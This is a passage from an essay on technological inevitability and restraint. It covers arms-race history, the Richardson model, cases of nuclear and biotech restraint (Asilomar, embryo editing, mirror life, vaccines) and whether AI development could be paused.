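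Wars have produced shorter separations that are easier to measure. Clancy describes research on the First World War, which found that scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. The two sides' paper titles grew less alike each year until the war ended, so the scientists were not simply making the same discoveries in parallel.

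During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and found nobody in the United States who could help. When contacts reopened, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet the arrival of Soviet mathematics did not much change the number of papers or their citations. Perhaps the most important results had already crossed the Iron Curtain, or each side had found them independently.

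### Late inventions and lasting accidents

Some inventions came long after people could have made them. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the thread across a loom by jerking a cord. It was made mostly of wood and string, and people had been weaving for thousands of years. A patent for a wheeled suitcase that a traveler could pull came in 1972, three years after the first moon landing. Low demand may partly explain such delays, since a wheeled suitcase is worth much less to someone who has a porter. But even strong demand does not always bring quick success. Potter reports more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831.

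Accidents of timing can also decide which version of a technology people end up with, which economists call path dependence. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that the standard 1870s keyboard layout survived because typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the layout most typists knew. He cited US Navy trials in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout soon made up the cost of retraining.

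Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy trials had poor controls, that Dvorak may have been involved in them, and that a more careful government study in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. Their criticism of the evidence is convincing. QWERTY shows that an early standard can last more than a century, but not that it kept out a much better one.

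Nuclear power is a better example. Once physicists had discovered fission, somebody would very likely have built a power reactor, but it need not have been one cooled by ordinary water, known as a light-water reactor. Robin Cowan recounts in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that the US Navy chose this design for its submarines, so manufacturers already had years of experience with it when a civilian market appeared. By the time rival designs were ready, it was entrenched. Cowan thinks light water may well have been an inferior choice for power stations, although nobody can say how good the other designs would have become with the same investment. The choice may also have affected safety, since some gas-cooled designs heat up more slowly when their cooling fails.

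### What competition does to the pace and direction

Rivalry motivates inventors. Merton cites a survey in which leading American scientists named it as the most frequent motive for their work after curiosity, and Lemley suggests that fear of losing a patent to a competitor may speed up invention. This evidence doesn't show that more competition always means more invention.

Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues tested how competition affects innovation among British companies in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). They treated an industry as more competitive when its profit margins were thinner, and measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. As competition increased, innovation rose and then fell, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

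They attribute the rise to firms that are level with each other. Competition reduces the profits these firms would make by standing still, so they innovate to get ahead. A firm that is well behind has less reason to innovate, because in a fiercely competitive industry it would earn little even if it caught up. When Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American data in 2013, he found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation instead of an upside-down U. Neither study measured how competition affects rare breakthroughs, and thin profit margins don't necessarily mean that firms are racing to develop the same technology. Still, one more competitor may do little to hasten a technology, and might even slow it down.

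The evidence is firmer that prices and policies change what people invent. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp examined American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that when energy became more expensive, inventors turned to ways of saving it or producing it from other sources. Much of the response came within about five years.

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied car-industry patents from 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more in electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and less in combustion engines. Companies also tended to stick with whichever technology they had worked on before. A government that wants a different technology would therefore do better to act early, before companies have built decades of expertise in the old one.

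Laws can also accidentally change what inventors compete to build, without making them compete any less. Lemley describes research on James Watt's steam-engine patent, which was so broad that rivals looked for designs it did not cover. One of these, the high-pressure engine, made steam power practical.

### Which kind of inevitability

Of the four things people mean by "inevitable", this history best supports eventual discovery, at least for capabilities that many people want and many are able to look for. It doesn't prove even that, since proof would require running history more than once and getting the same result, as Kelly points out. The claim that a technology will come soon has much weaker support, since genetics was lost for 35 years and a whole country's mathematicians were stuck on one problem for 20.

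The evidence is mostly against the claim that a technology must take the form people expect, since a navy's needs, a broad patent and a fuel tax have each changed what engineers built. Lists of inventions provide almost no evidence about whether wide use is inevitable, because they record who made something, not whether anyone adopted it. Mesoamerican potters, for example, put wheels on figurines, but the wheel did not come into wide use there.

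## Arms races and technologies that were held back

Mesoamerican states could do without carts partly because their neighbors had none either. A state has less choice when its neighbor gets a decisive new weapon, so if rivalry ever makes a technology unavoidable, we should expect to see it happen with weapons.

### The security dilemma

When one state arms to protect itself, it makes its neighbors less safe. They arm in turn, and the first state may end up no safer than it began. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the best-known account of it. The dilemma can arise even when nobody wants a war, because a government can count its neighbor's tanks but can't be sure what the neighbor means to do with them, or whether its next leader will have other plans.

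Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when a state can't tell its neighbor's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive weapons look alike | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states have reason to arm fast and strike first | States threaten each other by arming, but each can be fairly safe without matching its rival |
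| Defensive and offensive weapons look different | Peaceful states can show it by what they buy, but an aggressor has a good chance of winning | The safest case |

A fortress can threaten only those within range of its guns, whereas a long-range missile looks the same whether it is meant to deter an attack or begin one.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker meteorologist who drove ambulances in the First World War, put the action and reaction into two equations:

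dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which each country adds to its arms. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while *m* and *n* measure how much the cost and weariness of keeping its own arms hold each country back. The terms *g* and *h* are grievances or ambitions that would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

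Arms levels stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at *x* = (ng + ah)/(mn − ab) and *y* = (mh + bg)/(mn − ab). The two countries will settle at these levels if the restraints outweigh the reactions (mn > ab). If ab > mn, each increase in arms provokes a bigger one.

For a stable case, let *a* and *b* be 1, *m* and *n* be 2, and *g* and *h* be 10, so that mn is 4 and ab is 1. For a runaway case, swap the coefficients so that *a* and *b* are 2 and *m* and *n* are 1. If both countries start with no arms, each will have the following amount:

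| Years | Stable case | Runaway case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 191 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

Because the condition multiplies the two reactions together, one country reacting less strongly can be enough to stop a runaway race. If the second country in the runaway case cuts its reaction from 2 to 0.4, ab falls to 0.8 and the race settles at 150 for the first country and 70 for the second. A stable race can therefore still be very large.

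Goodwill also changes the runaway case, by making the outcome depend on how many arms the countries already have. Suppose *g* and *h* are −10, meaning that each country would rather disarm if the other did. If both have 12 units of arms, both will build more, but if both have 8, both will disarm completely. A fairly small cut by both sides could then reverse an arms race, much as a little more trust can change the outcome of a stag hunt.

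Richardson never specified what *x* and *y* measure, so they could stand for warheads, soldiers or budgets. The economist Ron Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, calls this both a strength and a weakness, since people can apply the model to almost anything but can't test it without adding their own interpretation. The model also has no decision-makers. It assumes that each country reacts to its rival's actual arms, which the Americans did not do in the two best-known races of the twentieth century.

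### Racing a German bomb that nobody was building

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Such fears helped turn American research into the Manhattan Project, the crash program that built the first atomic bombs. That same month, Hitler decided against a crash program, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). His armaments chief and his physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

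The Americans were slow to learn that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was not making progress toward a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. In November 1944, a scientific team following the Allied armies examined German papers and laboratories and found that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon.

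Work on the bomb continued after planners had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target, which happened as early as May 1943 according to *Always the target*, an article from the American research institute IEER. In April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves justified the bomb in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) as a way to end the remaining war sooner and to give the United States a lead that would keep it safe afterward.

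The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project to deter Hitler and left when that reason disappeared. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He later said the most common reason other scientists gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

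Almost none of these reasons involve a German bomb. Fear of a rival had started the project, but by 1944 it had money, momentum and other uses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Garrison Lovely's *Human level AI is not inevitable* says he was deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, the Manhattan Project's scientific director. The example of Rotblat's colleagues gives that idea some support, but possibility alone was not enough in Germany, whose physicists also knew about fission but did not build a bomb.

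A Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified a large effort, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article accepts that the scientists were right to push for the project in 1942. That reasoning was much weaker by the end of 1944. The article also says that no other country had a serious program during the war and that the Soviet Union built its own bomb faster by stealing American secrets. If so, an American refusal would probably have delayed nuclear weapons by years, though someone would very likely have built them eventually.

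### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), written for a senior official that May, record that in 1960 the CIA expected the Soviets to have 150 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, while the Army and Navy expected 50 and the Air Force 200.

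Spy planes and then satellites gradually corrected estimates of Soviet missile strength. In September 1961 a secret intelligence estimate, now in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner at the time, later wrote that the estimate had found exactly four missiles. The declassified text doesn't give that number, though its low end allows for only a few working launchers. By Ellsberg's account, the United States had about forty such missiles, so the gap was in America's favor.

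The September estimate attributes the small Soviet force mainly to a decision made around 1958. The first Soviet missile worked but was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so the Soviets built a few and worked on a better one, while encouraging others to believe they had many. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, attributes the American mistake to Soviet secrecy and boasting, poor intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of Soviet missile tests. The highest forecast came from the Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new American missiles. Its intelligence chief still insisted on about 50 Soviet launchers after the other agencies had lowered their estimates. This is a reason to ask who benefits from an estimate of a rival's strength, though it doesn't prove he was defending a budget.

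Richardson's equations show how much such mistakes can enlarge an arms race. In the stable case above, both countries stop at 10. If the first country believes its rival has three times the arms it really has, its reaction coefficient is effectively 3, and the race settles at 50 for the mistaken country and 30 for the other. If both make the same mistake, ab rises to 9 while mn stays at 4, and their arms grow without limit. The CIA's forecast of 150 was a larger error than the one in this example, at six to fifteen times the later estimate.

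According to Bird and Bird in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, alarm over Soviet missiles and satellites led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. They argue that this brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

The threat was at least partly real, though. The Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, and it later built a very large intercontinental force. Some of that later buildup may have been a reaction to the American one, or the Soviets may have built it anyway. It isn't possible to tell which from the numbers alone.

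Governments have even more trouble counting a rival's software than its missiles. The same article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who has warned that a country can easily fake AI progress and so provoke others into chasing abilities nobody has.

### What the race did to safety

People building weapons in a hurry had little time to learn what those weapons would do. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it was 15 (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

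Keeping weapons ready for instant use was dangerous too. In the early 1960s the US Air Force kept bombers with live hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise missile attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961, while officials still believed in the missile gap, one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped its two bombs. One bomb went through several of the steps toward detonation. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

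The political scientist Scott Sagan studied such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a faulty circuit set off the wrong signal, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, thinking that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan argued that safeguards can themselves cause accidents in a complicated system, and that military organizations under pressure tend to hide their mistakes instead of learning from them.

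There has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, but safeguards were weaker than they needed to be, especially in the years when each side most feared a surprise attack. The United States stopped its routine flights with live bombs in 1968, after two crashes had scattered plutonium in Spain and Greenland. By then it had fitted many weapons with code locks, and it later redesigned others so that a fire or crash was less likely to set them off. These improvements didn't require the Cold War to end, but they often came only after an accident.

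### States that gave up the bomb

President Kennedy said in March 1963 that an American president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Many more states could have acquired nuclear weapons. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, August 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states began or considered. States abandoned most of them, and South Africa dismantled six bombs it had already built.

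Countries often had a strong incentive to build nuclear weapons, since no other weapon deters an invader so well, but several ended their programs, for different reasons. Sweden worried about the cost and faced opposition at home. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to pressure from the United States, which could threaten to stop protecting them. Argentina and Brazil had less to fear from each other once civilians replaced their military rulers, and they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, added international inspections and a promise of help with civilian nuclear power.

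Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as their main evidence that people can't hold back a technology with no substitute. Dozens of states did hold back, but many of them had a partial substitute in a powerful ally's promise to defend them with its own nuclear weapons. Security promises can fail, though. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia and other countries, and Russia later invaded it. Other states may conclude that they need nuclear weapons of their own.

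Restraint also came too late to prevent nuclear weapons from being built, but it limited how many states had them and, to some extent, how many each state had. The United States and the Soviet Union held most of the roughly 70,000 warheads that existed in the mid-1980s, and the total has since fallen to about 12,000. Treaties backed by inspections helped, although the end of the Cold War probably mattered more. Thirty years of restraint has not proved permanent, and several of the agreements have ended. The United States left the treaty on missile defenses in 2002 and the one on medium-range missiles in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

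### An airliner and a power station

The US government began paying for a supersonic airliner in the 1960s, mainly because Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union had its own project. Supporters warned that America would fall behind in aviation. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere, and Congress stopped funding the airliner in March 1971.

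The supporters were right that others would go ahead, but this hardly mattered because the market for supersonic airliners barely existed. Only 14 Concordes ever carried passengers for airlines, all of them for the national carriers of the two countries that built it, and the last retired in 2003. Public opposition had helped to shrink the market by leading many countries, including the United States from 1973, to ban supersonic flights over land. Supersonic airliners also burned too much fuel to carry people cheaply. Congress was resisting national pride more than profit, so the case shows little about whether technologies that would make their builders rich can be held back.

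Nuclear power was held back in the United States even though it had buyers. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that it would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. American builders started and finished only one reactor between 1978 and 2023, which they began in 2013. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies how societies respond to powerful technologies, describes this history in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023). He blames a regulatory ratchet, in which each rule led to further rules until new plants were no longer profitable.

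AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight raised the cost of building American nuclear plants tenfold. Slower growth in electricity demand after the 1973 oil shock also held back nuclear power, and utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The two causes reinforced each other, because with few plants to build, builders stopped getting the practice that usually lowers costs. Countries that turned away from nuclear power didn't have to go without electricity, because they could use coal and gas.

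Competition between countries didn't rescue the nuclear industry. Italy banned reactors even though neighboring France built dozens. Heninger adds that even countries still building reactors mostly use types developed before 1970. A stall in one leading country seems to have slowed research nearly everywhere.

### Collecting the cases

Three surveys argue that such restraint is common. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace also notes that countries with very different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies without any treaty.

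More broadly, she claims that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence that a valuable invention can go undeveloped for years, but weaker evidence that people chose not to develop it, since penicillin was very hard to purify.

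AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Heninger has studied nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. A few respected people had a lot of influence. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

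But nobody could have collected those trillions. A company that cooled the planet could not have billed everyone who benefited, and a drug firm would have kept only part of the value of an earlier COVID vaccine. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, since the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

Maas has the longest list, with about 160 candidates. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a 10,000-megaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to design. He argues that any such list is too short, because projects dropped early leave few records. But he admits that it is often hard to tell why people dropped a project. Some looked too expensive or unlikely to work, and rivalries between departments ended others. He finds real concern about risk, treaties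 or public opinion in only a few cases.

The surveys collect cases of restraint without counting the times it failed, so they don't show how often restraint works. Ogburn and Thomas's list of repeated inventions has the opposite fault. Barnett and colleagues describe some failures of restraint. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism, and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

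### Whether AI is a harder case

These failures suggest an objection to all three surveys: AI is more profitable than most of the technologies people gave up, and harder to monitor. A nuclear plant takes many years to build and longer to earn back its cost. One reader of Heninger's essay replied that a company can train an AI system and start selling it within a year. The company also keeps much of the money it makes, while most of the benefit of cooling the planet would go to people other than whoever did it.

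Advocates of restraint concede much of this. AI Impacts notes that inspectors would soon recognize a half-built reactor, but might not be able to tell a data center training a dangerous system from one updating a search engine. It adds that controls as good as those on nuclear power might not be enough if a single AI system could do worldwide damage. Maas observes that states found it easier to abandon weapons that needed years of work before they were useful, whereas AI earns money while it is still being developed.

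Heninger replies that it is easier to stop people from inventing something than from copying it. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation crushes such a cluster, the innovation usually doesn't move abroad. The most capable AI also needs a lot of computing power, which is expensive and fairly easy to track. At several points in the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. He expects that algorithms would also improve more slowly if a long pause drove money and talent into other fields. His historical cases suggest that pauses of about 50 years are possible, but he doesn't claim that they show much about pauses of a thousand years.

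This answer is reasonable for systems that don't yet exist but less reassuring about existing ones, because a finished model is software and much easier to copy than a reactor. Heninger also wrote in 2023 that governments expected AI to be significant but not overwhelmingly so. If they come to expect more, they will have a stronger reason to resist a pause.

Grace questions whether AI is an arms race. In one of her two-player games, a player who builds AI loses 1 point. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 points from the other. When the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, each player does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt. Whatever the other player does, building is the better choice if the chance is below 45 per cent and the worse choice if it is above 90 per cent.

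Grace reports that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. With the payoffs in her game, two players who believed that would race. But she points out that the payoffs are made up, and that losing everything is surely more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. If a disaster means losing 100 points instead of 10, the risk at which the players would stop racing falls from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent, which is within the researchers' range.

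## Biotechnology under competition

Biologists have had to decide several times whether to pursue work that some of them thought could cause a disaster. Their potential gains ranged from almost nothing to a fortune, so their decisions help show how much restraint depends on the size of the reward.

### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s researchers learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a harmless bacterium might become dangerous once it carried a foreign gene. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. Many disliked the request, but Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone complied. Irving Johnson, who ran research at the drug company Eli Lilly, later wrote that his organization stopped too.

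About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks and compulsory showers. It also recommended using weakened bacteria that could barely survive outdoors, and deferred a few kinds of experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued detailed rules in June 1976.

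The pause delayed research less than its length suggests. Stern (1995) notes in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that related techniques advanced considerably while the splicing stopped. For example, a new method from Harvard made reading DNA about ten times faster. Once the rules were out, work resumed at great speed, and teams at Harvard, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and a tiny company called Genentech all tried to make bacteria produce insulin.

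Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that a researcher on the UCSF team soon broke the rules by copying the rat insulin gene with a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had provisionally approved but the director had not yet certified. The team learned of the mistake on March 1, 1977, destroyed the bacteria on March 19, and repeated the work with a certified carrier. In May the laboratory's directors announced their success to reporters without mentioning the breach. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer with similar experiments.

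Nobody was hurt, and Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent, so it is weak evidence that rivalry made the scientists careless. Their silence in May suggests more strongly that rivalry affected their conduct. In this case, the rule also made the team give up a carrier that was safer than the certified one.

The rules had a larger effect on how people made insulin. Work with human genes required the strictest containment, which Stern compares to a military germ warfare laboratory, and Harvard's team had to travel to such a laboratory in England to try it. Genentech instead built an insulin gene from chemicals, a method the rules treated much more leniently, and won the race in 1978. Its scientists worked around the restriction, much as engineers had designed around Watt's patent.

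Asilomar shows that competitors can all pause their work, at least when they are few, know one another, mostly depend on the same funders and expect to resume. The pause delayed the research by two years at most, and recombinant DNA now dominates biological research. Asilomar did not show how well the precautions would have contained a serious danger, because the danger turned out to be very small. Berg says that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. He doubts that the same approach would work where people have strong financial interests or deep moral disagreements.

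### Cloned and edited children

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Thirty years later, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, although the underlying science has advanced. A team in Oregon produced stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, a team in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, and companies will clone a customer's dog for tens of thousands of dollars.

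Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, so prohibition can't fully explain why people don't clone humans. Barnett and colleagues point to the slow competitive payoff, but a simpler reason is that hardly anyone wants to clone a person. Cook-Deegan, writing for a presidential commission in 1997, found it hard to imagine an urgent medical reason to do it, and infertile couples have other ways to have children. The Shanghai team transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers to get two living monkeys. A doctor with those odds would risk many miscarriages, and perhaps sick babies, for very few customers. Cloning therefore fits the claim that people eventually discover what is possible, but it's good evidence that they don't always use what they discover.

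Editing an embryo's genes has more obvious uses, since it could spare a child and all its descendants an inherited disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose embryos he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility to set an example as well as to be first. Most of his colleagues thought the technique was far too new to be safe, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

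This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one person could do the experiment even though almost everyone in the field opposed it. But as far as is publicly known, the only gene-edited children came from He's experiment. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he also wanted to start pregnancies with edited embryos, and Russian officials called the plan premature.

Investors have since become interested. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American startups that in 2025 were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 because of what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a conflict between founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which says it does only research and will work only in the United States. When NPR's *This startup wants to prove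 gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) came out in September, Origin was testing its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos, and Preventive was still in business. Preventive has reportedly raised $30 million and looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that draws on earlier press reports, reports that Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company is not rushing and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering human trials.

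Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering such trials. Tie hopes to gather enough safety data to change that, so the ban gives a company that wants American customers a reason to be careful. But a company that mainly wants to be first has a reason to leave. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge worries that Origin will move too fast, make a mistake and set back the whole field. If he is right, each company's recklessness would also hurt its rivals, who have little power to prevent it.

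Demand for embryo editing is still limited, because couples who carry a harmful mutation can often use IVF and choose an embryo without it. But one couple who spoke to NPR went through several rounds of IVF, obtained only one healthy embryo and lost the pregnancy. Rare diseases alone may not create much competition, but other companies already screen embryos for height and IQ. If editing could reliably improve a trait that parents compete over, families and perhaps countries would find it harder to refuse.

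### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Every known organism builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 38 scientists, warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop mirror bacteria, which could spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plants and animals, including people. Some of the scientists had hoped to build a mirror organism, but the group now recommended that nobody do so, even with built-in safeguards, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They wanted no new limits on most research into mirror molecules, which are useful in medicine and can't reproduce.

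Institutions responded unusually fast:

- Several American funders have said they will not support attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed an appeal against creating it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium.
- WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposed a global forum to agree on limits before anyone is able to build it.
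- In July 2026 the American government barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, though funded projects existed as late as 2019. Refusals by funders are probably a major reason. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) lists American, Chinese and European public agencies among the early supporters of mirror biology, and Adamala and colleagues think mirror life would need large investments. A scientist whom all the main agencies turn down can't easily find another backer for a project with no product to sell.

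The American policy still leaves a gap for privately funded work of this kind, and states that stopping all of it would require new law. Cook-Deegan describes how private IVF clinics carried on using their patients' fees when the federal government would not fund IVF research. By 1988, a congressional agency had concluded that the government had lost its most direct way to influence the field. Work on mirror bacteria has no comparable paying customers, at least for now.

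Scientists also lose little by giving up something that nobody can yet make. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts mirror life 10 to 30 years away. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that researchers in Minnesota recently assembled an ordinary, non-mirror synthetic cell that copied its genes and divided for a few generations. It also cites Amodei's view that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the path to mirror bacteria. The case shows that scientists can give up an ambition before a race has started, but so far it provides little evidence about whether someone will eventually make mirror life.

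If the warning is right, winning such a race would be worthless, because the bacteria would also harm the country that made them. In the terms of the earlier games, rushing would be the worse choice whatever the other side did, but only for players who believe the warning. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect the danger to come from people who reject the warning, think they can control the risks, or want a weapon. They advise the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is trying. They warn that an alliance that excluded China could start the competition it was meant to prevent.

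### Vaccines and their regulators

People want vaccines quickly, so the issue is how much testing is still done despite the hurry. On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a trial involving about 1.8 million children. The American government licensed it the same day. A charity had already ordered millions of doses so that children could be vaccinated before summer, when polio usually spread.

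Salk's vaccine contained killed virus, but Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California, failed to kill all of it in some batches. The faulty vaccine infected tens of thousands of children, some of whom passed the virus to their families and neighbors. It paralyzed more than 160 people and killed ten (physician Paul Offit, *The Cutter Incident*, 2005).

During the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory had each tested the vaccine. After licensing, the government relied mainly on the companies' own records. Cutter had found live virus in several earlier batches and thrown them away, and no rule required it to report this. A government scientist, Bernice Eddy, had also found live virus in Cutter's samples, but her superiors did not act on her warning.

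Much of the hurry came from frightened parents rather than from competition among the five licensed companies, and a monopoly under the same pressure might have made the same mistake. The failure was in the inspection. The government suspended vaccinations in May, required better tests and greatly enlarged the office that regulated vaccines. In 1958 a jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but had to compensate the victims anyway, which gave other manufacturers a reason to be more careful than the rules required.

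The race for a Covid-19 vaccine was bigger and faster. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, provided the FDA authorized or approved the vaccine. In August it agreed to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for the same number. These guarantees made the race less winner-take-all, since several companies could sell everything they made. Pfizer would also earn nothing from its contract by finishing early with a vaccine that failed. Governments paid some companies to start manufacturing before the trial results were in, which saved months without shortening the trials.

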